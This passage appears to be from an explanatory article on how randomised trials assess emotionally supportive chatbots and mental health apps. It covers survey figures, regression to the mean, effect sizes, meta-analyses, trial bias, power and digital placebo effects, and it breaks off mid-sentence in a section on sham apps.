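# Randomised trials of emotionally supportive chatbots: what the standards for mental health apps can and cannot settle

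## What does it take to show that a chatbot improves wellbeing?

Emotionally supportive chatbots are programs that people talk to in ordinary language about stress, low mood, loneliness or trouble with other people. Psychologists mainly use randomised controlled trials to test whether these programs help. Such trials assign people by chance to an intervention or a comparison group, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the intervention. Psychologists have run well over a hundred of these trials on mental health apps, but trials of everyday assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people now use for emotional support, only began to appear in 2025.

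In a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% said they had used AI for emotional support, company or socialising in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the survey for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, before enrolling the respondents in a month-long trial (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Of the people who reported such use, 68% had used general assistants and 5% had used products sold as companions; they could select more than one product (AI Security Institute, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

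The 33% is probably somewhat high for the UK population at the time. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users are comfortable online. Enock and Margetts (2026) used the same site in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and 92.7% of their 2,002 respondents had tried a chatbot at least once. An Ipsos survey they cite put the national figure at 58% in 2026.

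The wording of the survey question matters at least as much. In the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults (more than 25 million people) said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported 27% of US adult internet users, but its much broader measure included people who chat with AI to amuse themselves.

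### Three kinds of chatbot

A purpose-built chatbot is designed to deliver mental health support. Two examples are Therabot and Woebot, which checks in with users by text, encourages them to track their mood and teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The developers of many older products wrote the replies in advance. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies, 18 of which tested a chatbot that followed fixed rules. Researchers can read such a chatbot's script and know fairly precisely what the trial tested.

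Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, as friends or partners. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, are assistants for any task. Some people use them for emotional support, although nobody designed them as a treatment. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) make much the same distinction in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, and point out that most research on companionship has studied dedicated companion products and paid less attention to the everyday emotional use of general assistants.

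These labels describe products, but people do not always use a product as its label suggests. Of the users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. Yet 19% had given their chatbot a name and 31% considered it a friend. Loose use of the word "companion" may also explain why 20.2% of Enock and Margetts's respondents said they had tried one, when the figures from Kirk and colleagues imply about 2% of their sample. For a trial, the product matters more than the label its users give it, because a good result for Woebot is evidence about Woebot's exercises, which ChatGPT may never offer.

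### Why satisfied users and falling scores prove little

In the Elon survey, 77% of users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, while 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. The wider public is more pessimistic. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, more people thought chatbots hurt than helped those who use them for social and mental health support (Yam, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). On loneliness, 39% thought chatbots hurt and 19% thought they helped (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026).

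Neither poll measures an effect. A user who feels better after a conversation cannot know how they would have felt without it, and most of the sceptics are judging the effect on other people. The Elon sample is also skewed towards people who liked using AI in these ways, because the pollsters questioned those who had done so within the past six months. Anyone who tried it before then, disliked it and stopped is missing from the 77%.

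Giving users a questionnaire before they start and again some weeks later looks more rigorous, but their scores may improve even if the chatbot does nothing. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and from there they are likely to get better. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, as did almost half of those with severe psychological distress. *Not just spontaneous remission* lists several reasons why people improve: many psychological disorders wax and wane, stressful events pass, and distress beyond a certain point prompts people to cope or those around them to help. Someone who seeks care may also ring a friend or take sick leave that week. A person who first confides in ChatGPT just after a break-up will probably feel better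 in two months, whatever ChatGPT replied.

Scores also fall for a purely statistical reason. Suppose 900 people have the same tendency to low mood. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 with higher scores for worse symptoms, each of them averages 10 over the year, but in any one week a third happen to score 6, a third 10 and a third 14. A company invites everyone who scores 14 this week to try its chatbot, and all 300 sign up, but none of them opens it. A month later, by chance, 100 of them score 6, 100 score 10 and 100 score 14, so the group's average has fallen four points, from 14 to 10.

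Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real people differ in their usual level, which makes the drop smaller than in the example. If *r* is the correlation between scores a month apart, a group that starts a distance *D* above the average is expected to fall by (1 − *r*) × *D*. In the example *r* is zero, so the group falls by the full four points. If *r* were 0.6, it would fall by 1.6 points.

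*Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* reports a similar pattern in real patients, from three trials of treatment for depression. Patients who said at follow-up that they felt "the same" had still improved on the inventory, by 4.4 points in one trial and 6.4 in the other two. The trials had recruited people with high scores, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the improvement. Six of the 32 studies of purpose-built chatbots that Jabir and colleagues reviewed were before-and-after studies with no comparison group, so their results cannot separate the chatbot's effect from any of these other causes.

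### What a randomised trial adds

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people who score about 14 on the PHQ-9. A computer picks 100 at random to receive a chatbot. The other 100 form the comparison group, which in this trial is a waitlist, meaning they will get the chatbot when the trial is over. Eight weeks later, the chatbot group averages 8.5 and the waitlist group averages 10.

The chatbot group has improved by 5.5 points, but the waitlist group has improved by four points without the chatbot, so the chatbot's estimated effect is the remaining 1.5 points. **Random assignment** justifies this subtraction. Because chance alone decided who went where, the groups are alike on average in how ill they are, how motivated they are, how many friends they have and how recently their relationships ended, as well as in everything nobody measured. Regression to the mean lowers both groups' scores equally.

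A trial measures a chatbot's effect relative to a **comparison group**, so the same chatbot might do much better than a waitlist but no better than keeping a diary.

Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert their results to a common unit. The **standardised effect size**, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the averages differ by 1.5 points and the SD is 5 points, *d* is 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3. By a rough convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A *d* of 0.3 means the average person in the chatbot group is doing better than about 62% of the comparison group.

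Authors sometimes apply the same arithmetic to a single group before and after therapy. The result then measures how much people changed over that time, including change from natural recovery and regression to the mean. In *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*, the average PHQ-9 score of 1,554 service users fell from 10.75 to 7.81. With an SD of about 6, that gives a *d* of 0.48. Comparing this figure with the 0.3 from the invented trial would not show that mindfulness works better than the chatbot.

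A different sample of two hundred people would have given a somewhat different result, and the **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points, so the benefit could be too small for anyone to notice or it could be substantial. With 400 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 2.2 points. If an interval includes zero, the trial has not detected an effect, but it has not shown that there is none. A narrow interval around zero is much stronger evidence of no effect than a wide one.

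Some people who are given a chatbot never use it or soon stop. Suppose 40 of the 100 gave up after a week and ended on an average of 10, while the 60 who continued ended on 7.5. Counting only those 60 gives a difference of 2.5 points and a *d* of 0.5 instead of 0.3. That comparison is unfair because the waitlist group still includes people who would have given up, and because those who continued may already have been recovering. An **intention-to-treat analysis** counts everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they actually used, and so gives a difference of 1.5 points. Strictly, it estimates the effect of offering people the chatbot. It also depends on getting a final questionnaire from those who lost interest, which is often hard.

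### Treating a disorder and raising wellbeing

"Improves wellbeing" can mean two different things: relieving a disorder such as depression in people who have it, or making people who are mostly well feel better, or less lonely, than they otherwise would. Among 32 studies of purpose-built chatbots, Jabir and colleagues counted 17 that aimed at wellbeing and 21 that aimed at treating or monitoring symptoms, with some overlap. Of the 32 studies, 23 had recruited healthy adults.

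How much change a trial can detect depends strongly on participants' starting scores. In the mindfulness data, 40.58% of the people who entered above the clinical cut-off for depression made a reliable improvement, meaning one too large to be plausible as measurement error. Among those who entered below the cut-off, 7.58% did. Part of that gap is regression to the mean again, since people selected for high scores tend to score lower when measured a second time. Another part is that people with low scores have less room to improve. Somebody who starts at 3 on the PHQ-9 can improve by three points at most. A trial in the general population could therefore find almost no change in depression scores from a chatbot that would help depressed people considerably. Success in depressed patients would also be very weak evidence that a chatbot helps the average ChatGPT user.

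Four questionnaires recur in this research. In all of them people rate themselves.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Questions | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression symptoms over the past two weeks | 9 | 0–27 | Worse symptoms |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety symptoms over the past two weeks | 7 | 0–21 | Worse symptoms |
| WHO-5 | Wellbeing over the past two weeks | 5 | 0–100 | Better wellbeing |
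| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | 20 | 20–80 | More loneliness |

Clinicians commonly treat a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as a sign of probable depression that needs a proper assessment. The WHO-5 measures good states, such as feeling cheerful or waking up rested, so it leaves more room for improvement in people who are not ill. Shortened versions with their own score ranges are common. For example, Kirk and colleagues used an eight-question form of the UCLA scale, which is usually scored from 8 to 32.

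Researchers developed the standards for mental health app trials around products with largely fixed content. Participants had signed up to get help with a problem, and the comparison group did not have the product. A general-purpose chatbot writes new replies in every conversation, its users may have come for help with something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet, and people in any comparison group can open it on their own phones. It is therefore unclear which lessons from the app trials still hold for a product that nobody prescribes and many people already use.

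## How much do unguided mental health apps help?

On average, mental health apps reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. This estimate comes from *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 176 randomised trials. A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The effect was 0.28 for depression, across about 33,600 participants, and 0.26 for generalised anxiety, across about 22,400. Because the samples are so large, the confidence intervals are narrow, at 0.23 to 0.33 for depression and 0.21 to 0.31 for anxiety, according to The Mental Elf's summary of the analysis, *Apps for depression and anxiety*.

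Most of these apps were unguided, meaning that people used them without a therapist or coach. Only 14% offered human guidance, and the reviewers excluded apps used as part of face-to-face therapy. According to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, 43% of the trials took volunteers without selecting them for symptoms, 26% required a score above a cut-off, and 6% required a diagnosis. More than half of the trials followed people for four weeks or less. The effect of 0.28 therefore mostly reflects a few weeks' use, often by people with little depression to relieve. Apps aimed mainly at depression had a larger effect, at 0.38.

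Five years earlier, *Standalone smartphone apps for mental health* (Weisel, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2019) had far fewer trials to draw on. It found 19, with 3,681 participants, all adults with raised symptoms. Across six trials, the effect on depression was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.57. The effect on anxiety was not significant, meaning that its interval included zero. The reviewers concluded that they could not recommend apps as a treatment on their own. The estimate for depression has changed little since then but is now far more precise.

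A 2025 update by Fuhrmann, Kulke, Berking and others covered 72 trials and 21,702 participants. According to HealthManagement.org's *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms*, it found benefits for depression, anxiety and sleep, but no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, self-injury, alcohol misuse or smoking. In 2019, a handful of trials had shown a clear benefit of 0.39 for smoking, which suggests that results from only a few trials may not hold up.

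The newest large analysis, *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026), covers 169 trials and 41,807 participants. Because 136 of those trials were already in the 2024 meta-analysis, it is not independent confirmation. To find out which techniques help, the researchers compared which of 34 techniques each group received with how much the group's symptoms changed. Many common techniques had similar associations with improvement in depression, including education about mental health (0.31), relaxation (0.30) and questioning unhelpful thoughts (0.29).

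That similarity is less informative than it looks because app groups received about seven techniques on average and comparison groups fewer than one. The presence of almost any technique therefore mainly identifies the people who got an app. Kraiss and colleagues suggest that a factor shared by the techniques, or how engaging the apps are, may explain part of the result. Nobody had randomly assigned the techniques, so the analysis cannot show whether, for example, relaxation works better than keeping a gratitude list.

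Reviewers who pooled other sets of trials have reported average effects on depression from 0.08 to 0.49. The highest comes from *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* (2026), a review of programs that doctors in Germany can prescribe. One product, Deprexis, dominated its 17 trials. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression* (2026) reported an effect of 0.46, also from 17 trials, in people with mild to severe depression, who had more room to improve. The lowest estimate, 0.08, comes from *Effectiveness and Minimum Effective Dose of App-Based Mobile Health Interventions* (2022) and had a confidence interval that included zero. For apps aimed at the general population, *Mobile Apps That Promote Emotion Regulation, Positive Mental Health, and Well-being* (2021) reported 0.24 for symptoms and 0.17 for wellbeing.

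Apps also differ in their effects, so somebody choosing one cannot assume that it will perform like the average. For the German programs, the reviewers calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall, and it ran from a benefit of 1.11 to a harm of 0.14. In *Efficacy of Digital Health Interventions for Insomnia*, Gao and Li (2026) found a much larger average effect, a reduction of 0.91 in the severity of insomnia, but the prediction interval still included zero.

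### What an effect of 0.28 looks like

On the PHQ-9, 0.28 SD is about 1.4 points if the SD is 5, and 1.7 points if it is 6. People answer each of the nine questions on a scale from 0 to 3. A one-point drop could mean that someone who slept badly on more than half the days now sleeps badly on several days, with the other eight answers unchanged.

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the two curves overlap by 89%. A randomly chosen app user will be better off than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

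The **number needed to treat** is the number of people who must receive an app for one extra person to reach some chosen level of improvement. Linardon and colleagues put it at 11.5 for depression and 12.4 for anxiety. The number depends on how many people would have improved that much without the app. If 20% would have, a shift of 0.28 SD raises the share to 28.7%, which is 8.7 extra people in every hundred, or one in 11.5. With the same shift, the number needed to treat is 17 if only 10% would have improved anyway, and nine if half would have.

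Numbers needed to treat can differ between reviews because of the formula used, so care is needed when comparing them. Weisel and colleagues gave 5.4 for an effect of 0.33, which makes apps look twice as good as in the later analysis. Their figure matches a different formula, which uses random pairs like the one above. It subtracts the chance that the app user is worse off from the chance that they are better off, then divides 1 by the result. By that formula, an effect of 0.28 gives 6.4 instead of 11.5.

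### How good the trials are

Reviewers rate each trial's **risk of bias**, the chance that a weakness in its design or conduct has distorted the result. Kraiss and colleagues judged that 79% of their 169 trials had a low risk of bias in how they generated the random sequence. Only 39% had a low risk for allocation concealment, which prevents whoever enrols participants from knowing which group the next person will join. Without it, a researcher might hold back a severely depressed volunteer until the next place is on the waitlist. Some of the other 61% probably concealed the sequence but didn't report it, because the reviewers had a separate rating for insufficient information.

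Blinding is a more serious problem. In a blind trial, participants do not know whether they are getting the real treatment. Only 30% of the trials had a low risk of bias for blinding of participants and staff. In most app trials people rate their own mood, so someone who knows they got the app, and hoped it would work, may give slightly more positive answers. For blinding of the people who assess the outcome, 97% of trials were rated low risk. That figure is inflated because Kraiss and colleagues automatically gave a low-risk rating to trials that used only self-report, where the participant is the assessor. The risk of bias from dropout was low in 47% of trials.

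Kraiss and colleagues also write that only seven trials had a low risk on four or more of the seven items. This cannot be right, because their own percentages imply that the average trial had a low risk on about four and a half items. The percentages for individual items are a better guide.

Other reviewers have also found few trials with a low risk of bias. According to the Mental Elf, 6% of trials in the 2024 meta-analysis met all five criteria for low risk of bias and another 21% met four. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* (2024) rated 26 of 36 trials as high risk and two as low risk.

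Trial quality has improved little over time. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, scored the 176 trials on 20 indicators and looked for trends between 2011 and 2023. In the main analysis, the only improvements were that more trials registered their plans in advance and more reported harms. Still, fewer than 35% of the trials reported harms. Fewer than 20% were replications, so the evidence for a particular app is often a single study.

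The 2024 estimate held up when Linardon, Torous and colleagues removed the trials at higher risk of bias, so it is unlikely that a few very poor trials produced the whole result. This check is less reassuring about weaknesses that nearly all the trials share, such as self-rated outcomes, or about the 60% of trials that compared an app with a waitlist or no treatment, which tends to produce larger effects.

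### Why small trials exaggerate

A trial's **power** is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the true effect in SDs. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that a trial of a useless treatment should give a false alarm only 5% of the time, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect means recruiting four times as many people.

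| True effect | Points on the PHQ-9, if the SD is 5 | People per group for 80% power | Chance of detection with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.4 | 200 | 51% |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 390 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1,570 | 11% |

These are numbers of people who complete the final questionnaire. If a quarter drop out, a trial that needs 200 per group has to recruit about 270 per group.

Most app trials fall well short of that. The trials in the 2024 meta-analysis average about 190 people, or 95 per group. The 92 trials in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mental Health App RCTs* average 182 people, and the 72 in the 2025 update average about 300. A few large studies probably raise these averages above the size of a typical trial.

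Adequate trials exist. Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a digital intervention on mental health symptoms in adults*, randomised 825 people with chronic illnesses to three groups of about 275. People who used a digital program of exercise, meditation and coping skills on their own scored 2.6 points better than those on the waitlist on a 42-point scale of anxiety and depression.

Trials with low power often miss real effects, but they can also make apps look more effective than they are. Suppose an app's true effect is 0.28 and many research teams each test it with 50 people per group. Their estimates will scatter around 0.28 by chance, and only those above about 0.39 will be statistically significant. Roughly 29% of the teams will get a significant result, and their estimates will average 0.52. If journals publish only those trials, a meta-analysis of the published work will estimate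 an effect nearly twice the true one.

If the true effect is only 0.10, about 7% of the teams will find a statistically significant benefit, but those teams' estimates will average 0.48. A reader of the journals could hardly tell the two apps apart. With 800 people per group, nearly every trial of the better app would reach significance, so this problem would almost disappear for that app.

This tendency for positive results to be published more often is called **publication bias**. Reviewers look for it by checking whether small trials report larger effects than big ones. A common correction, trim-and-fill, estimates how many small trials with weaker results are missing, adds estimated results for them and recalculates the average. *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* (2021) pooled changes from before to after app use, and adding six estimated studies lowered the effect from 0.62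 to 0.52. In the 2025 update, the correction also reduced the effects on depression and anxiety to a size considered small, while the effect on sleep was stable.

The correction for publication bias involves guesswork, because small trials may report larger effects for other reasons. For example, the researchers may have known their participants and pressed them to keep using the app. The 2024 analysis by Linardon and colleagues does not depend on this correction. They included unpublished trials and got similar results after removing the small ones. Publication bias may still have raised their estimate of 0.28 somewhat, but it probably did not double it.

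### Does a small average effect matter?

The argument for apps is that they can reach huge numbers of people cheaply. If a health service gave an app to a million people and the number needed to treat were 11.5, about 87,000 more of them would improve. Many would otherwise have been on a waiting list with no help. Simply Psychology makes this case, and adds that apps did about as well as face-to-face therapy when trials compared them directly. The second claim is weak because it comes from five comparisons for depression, which are too few to show that the two are equally good.

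The economic evidence is encouraging, but most of it isn't about unguided apps. Farahain and Abdul Manaf (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Digital Mental Health Interventions in Community-Based Care*, reviewed 20 evaluations, 13 of which found the program good value for money. The case was strongest for guided online therapy, which requires paying a guide. Many of the studies followed people for a year or less and compared the program with a waitlist or usual care.

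Sceptics doubt that anyone would notice a difference of 1.4 points, and the average alone can't show whether they are right. Every user might improve by 1.4 points, which few would feel, or a fifth might improve by seven points while the rest didn't benefit. Linardon and colleagues found that final scores were slightly less spread out in the app groups than in the comparison groups. If apps helped some people a lot and others not at all, the scores would normally be more spread out. The narrower spread fits better with a modest benefit for many people, or with a larger one for those who started out worst.

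It is also uncertain whether the benefit is real. If half of the 0.28 effect came from biased answers and missing trials, about 41,000 extra people among the million users would improve, instead of 87,000. That would still be worthwhile for a cheap product. But if the true effect were close to zero, reaching more people would not help, and any harms would grow with the number of users. Most trials did not report harms, so nobody can yet calculate the net benefit.

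The apps in the trials also don't closely match the apps people can get. In a review of 110 studies of self-guided apps, 52% of the tested apps were available to download, and availability did not correlate with how well an app had worked (described in Orygen's *New research reveals disconnect between the science of mental health apps*, 2026). The argument from scale is therefore fairly strong when a health service offers a well-tested app to people who would otherwise wait, but much weaker when somebody searches an app store for "anxiety" and downloads the first result.

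## How much of an app's benefit is a placebo effect?

Some people who feel better after using a mental health app would have improved just as much with any app that looked helpful. Torous and Firth named this the **digital placebo effect** in a 2016 article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. The improvement comes from expectation, attention or the ritual of using a device rather than from the app's specific content. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (2019) likens people's faith in technology to the response to a placebo pill. Someone who opens an app every evening has a reason to hope, ten quiet minutes and a daily prompt to notice their mood, all of which could help even if the app's exercises had no effect.

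### What each comparison group can rule out

A trial can separate such influences from the app's content only if the comparison group experiences them too. The table lists comparisons from weakest to most demanding.

| Comparison group | What its members get | What a better result in the app group cannot be due to | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Questionnaires only | Natural recovery, regression to the mean | Expectation, attention, biased answers |
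| Waitlist | The app, after the trial | Natural recovery, regression to the mean | All of the above, and harm from waiting |
| Usual care | Their normal care, which the app group also gets | The above, and the normal care itself | Expectation and attention from the app |
| Information only | Web pages or a leaflet about health | The above, and being given something to read | Higher hopes for the app than for a leaflet |
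| Sham app | A credible app without the key ingredient | Most expectation and attention, if the sham is equally engaging | A dull or unconvincing sham |
| Another active treatment | For example, an online course of therapy | Most of what any decent treatment provides | The other treatment being a poor one |

If an app only matches another active treatment, as in the few comparisons with therapy mentioned earlier, both may work or neither may.

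The names of these groups are less reliable than the table suggests. In *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023) sorted comparison groups into 11 types and five grades of strength. They point out that "usual care" can mean anything from permission to seek help elsewhere to a course of medication and psychotherapy, and that some papers call a usual-care group a waitlist. One research team might count a mood diary as a treatment, while another counts it as a sham or as no treatment. A reader who sees only "control group" in a summary cannot tell what the app outperformed.

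Researchers like waitlists because they are cheap and everybody eventually gets the app, but a waitlist can exaggerate the app's benefit. People who expect an app in eight weeks may put off joining a running club or calling a therapist. They also know they have received nothing yet, and may be disappointed or see little reason to report an improvement.

In the invented trial described earlier, the chatbot group improved by 5.5 points on the PHQ-9 and the waitlist group by 4, a difference of 1.5 points. Suppose the waitlist group would have improved by 4.5 points if nobody had promised them anything. The chatbot's benefit over no treatment would then be 1 point, and the 1.5-point difference would overstate it by half.

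The size of this inflation is hard to estimate. Tong et al. (2023) found signs that people on waitlists in trials of digital treatments for depression recover spontaneously, but waiting might still slow that recovery. Trials of psychological treatments for depression tend to report larger effects against a waitlist than against no treatment. This would be consistent with waiting slowing recovery, though the trials may also differ in other ways. Goldberg and colleagues put waitlists and no treatment in the same category, so a reviewer who follows their scheme cannot see the difference.

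### Effects shrink against stronger comparisons

According to Simply Psychology, most of the 176 trials that Linardon and colleagues pooled had an inactive comparison group, such as a waitlist, while 23% used a placebo app and 11% used usual care. Apps had larger effects on depression when the comparison was inactive. The Mental Elf reports the same pattern for anxiety, but Simply Psychology reports it only for trials in which anxiety was the main target. The average effect of 0.28 therefore comes mostly from trials with inactive comparisons, and an app's advantage over a placebo app is probably smaller.

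Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health*, reviewed 14 meta-analyses of 145 trials. They classified 34 effect sizes by what the comparison group received. "Inactive" groups got nothing beyond what the app group also received. "Active" groups got some other activity, whether or not it was meant as treatment. "Specific" groups got something meant as treatment. The "non-specific" category combined waitlists with activities not meant as treatment.

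The simple average of their figures is 0.41 for the nine inactive comparisons, 0.31 for the 13 non-specific ones, 0.17 for the five active ones and 0.16 for the five specific ones. (The other two tested an app or text messages as an addition to treatment.) These averages mix different outcomes and include text-message programs for smokers, so comparing figures for the same outcome from the same review is safer. The table does this for three of the meta-analyses: two from 2017 by Firth, Torous and colleagues (one on depression, one on anxiety) and one from 2019 by Linardon's team. The depression figure for inactive groups comes from *Mobile Apps for Mental Health Issues* (Lecomte, Potvin and colleagues, 2020).

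| Outcome and review | Effect against inactive groups | Effect against active groups |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, Firth 2017 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Anxiety, Firth 2017 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Anxiety, Linardon 2019 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Stress, Linardon 2019 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The effect is 44% to 81% smaller when the comparison group is given something to do. On the PHQ-9, with an SD of 5 points, the effect in the first row falls from 2.8 points to 1.1. According to Psychiatric News (2017), the researchers who found this thought the gap suggested that some of the improvement came simply from having a device.

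But the gap is a poor measure of the placebo effect. Part of it may be waitlist inflation, and part may be the benefit of the other activity, since some active groups received real treatments. National Elf Service's *Smartphone apps for depression* noted that only six of the active comparisons in the depression review were apps. The trials also weren't randomly assigned a type of comparison group. A team with the money for a convincing alternative may also run a more careful trial, which alone could shrink the measured effect.

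Meditation apps are an exception, because most of their measured effect remained when they were compared with other treatments. Their effect on depression was 0.35 against inactive groups and 0.28 against other treatments, across five trials with 981 participants. For anxiety, the effects were 0.31 and 0.26, although the second was not quite statistically significant. If having a device explained most of the benefit of every app, these effects should have shrunk much more. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* reports a similar result for mindfulness apps, whose effect on depression fell only from 0.36 to 0.27, though the second figure comes from two trials.

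In their 2022 review, Goldberg and colleagues called evidence "highly suggestive" if it came from more than 1,000 participants and had a probability below one in a million of arising by chance if the app had no effect. For symptoms and quality of life, apps reached that grade only in comparisons with inactive groups. Comparisons with active groups fell short partly because their samples were small. By the formula given earlier, a trial needs about 50 people per group to detect an effect of 0.56, but about 325 to detect an effect of 0.22.

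Based on these figures, roughly half of an app's apparent benefit over a waitlist seems not to depend on the app's specific content. That share could be much lower for some kinds of app and higher for others. It includes distortion from the waitlist comparison as well as the placebo effect.

### Trials with a sham app

A sham app should look credible and take about as much time as the real one, but leave out the ingredient researchers think works. Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, found 313 comparative trials of digital treatments for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Only 68 (22%) used a sham, and no team had validated its sham beforehand.

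In 48 of the 68 trials, the developers replaced the active ingredient with something neutral, such as general health advice. In six they removed it. The sham version of PEAR-004, an app for schizophrenia, showed a timer in place of coping strategies. Seven trials used an ingredient aimed at a different problem, and another seven used a weaker version of the product. *Digitally managing depression* (Kandola, Edwards and colleagues, 2023), for example, compared a depression app called juli with a limited version of the same app. All these methods require knowing which ingredient matters, and that is much less clear for a chatbot that writes new replies each time.

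Anxiety researchers have built some of the sham programs that most closely match the real ones. In attention bias modification, a screen shows two words, one threatening and one neutral, and then a letter appears where one of them was. In the real training, the letter always replaces the neutral word, which is supposed to teach anxious people to look away from threats. Teng and colleagues (2019) gave some of their 82 participants an otherwise identical sham in which the letter replaced either word at random.

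Both groups ended up less anxious than a waitlist group, but the real training did no better than the sham. The supposed active ingredient apparently added little or nothing, though a trial this small could have missed a modest benefit. Enock and colleagues had found a similar result in 2014 in a trial with 429 participants that used faces instead of words. They suggested that distraction and confidence in a computerised treatment might explain the improvement. Teng and colleagues suggested that the sham sessions might have helped because participants practised ignoring irrelevant things and concentrating on a task.

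Two other trials used the same sham, an online program of general health information called HealthWatch, and got different results. Batterham and colleagues (2018) compared FitMindKit, a set of short exercises for anxiety, depression and related problems, with HealthWatch. Their 194 participants improved about equally with either program. Deady and colleagues (2016) compared DEAL, a program for depression and problem drinking, with HealthWatch in 104 participants. DEAL did better at first, but the difference had gone by the later follow-up. Because participants engaged more with HealthWatch or liked it more, DEAL's early advantage suggests that its content had some effect of its own.

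Bos and colleagues could classify 32 sham-controlled trials by their results. The real product did better than the sham in 20 of them. Both groups improved in 13 of those 20, and only the group with the real product improved in the other seven. In the remaining 12 trials, the two groups improved about equally in ten and neither improved in two, one of which was the PEAR-004 trial. The trials covered stroke, insomnia, attention problems and other conditions, so 20 out of 32 is not a success rate for depression apps. Researchers may also have left some disappointing trials unpublished.

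A badly designed sham can mislead in either direction. A boring sham makes a useless app look effective, because people lose interest in the sham and stop expecting it to help. A sham with helpful content can hide the benefit of a good app. To tell these problems apart, readers need to know how much people used and liked each product, but only 11 of the 43 sham-controlled trials with results reported this.

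### How much do people improve with a sham?

Two meta-analyses by Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues measured how much symptoms improved in sham groups alone. In *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators on Generalized Anxiety* (2025), anxiety fell by 0.28 SD across 32 trials. In *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (2026), depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 0.44 SD across 30 trials and 5,680 participants, or about 2.2 points if one SD is 5 points.

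The figures for shams do not show that placebo explains all of the 0.28 average effect of apps, because they are before-and-after changes, which include natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any placebo effect. Hosono and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these causes because they had no untreated groups. Depression scores fell by 0.69 SD among people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and by 0.30 among people who were not patients. People who started with higher scores also improved more, as expected from regression to the mean.

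A trial needs at least three groups to isolate the placebo effect. Suppose the invented trial had also included a sham group that improved by five points and an untreated group that improved by 4.5. The chatbot's 1.5-point advantage over the waitlist would then include half a point because waiting held people back, half a point from the placebo effect and half a point from the chatbot's content. Researchers could not separate these effects by comparing the chatbot only with the waitlist, nor could they measure the placebo effect by comparing it only with the sham.

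The kind of sham may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In the anxiety analysis, people improved less with shams that only removed the active ingredient than with shams that replaced it with something else, possibly because replacement content is often mildly helpful. The depression analysis found no clear difference between kinds of sham.

### Blinding and expectation

A placebo pill can look exactly like the real drug, but participants can see an app's content, and those who have read that the trial is testing a course of cognitive behavioural therapy will notice if there are no exercises. People on a waitlist always know which group they are in. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends sham devices in trials of digital treatments, according to *Benefits and barriers associated with using cognitive–behavioral therapy to treat obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2025), but a sham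 that patients cannot detect is still hard to build.

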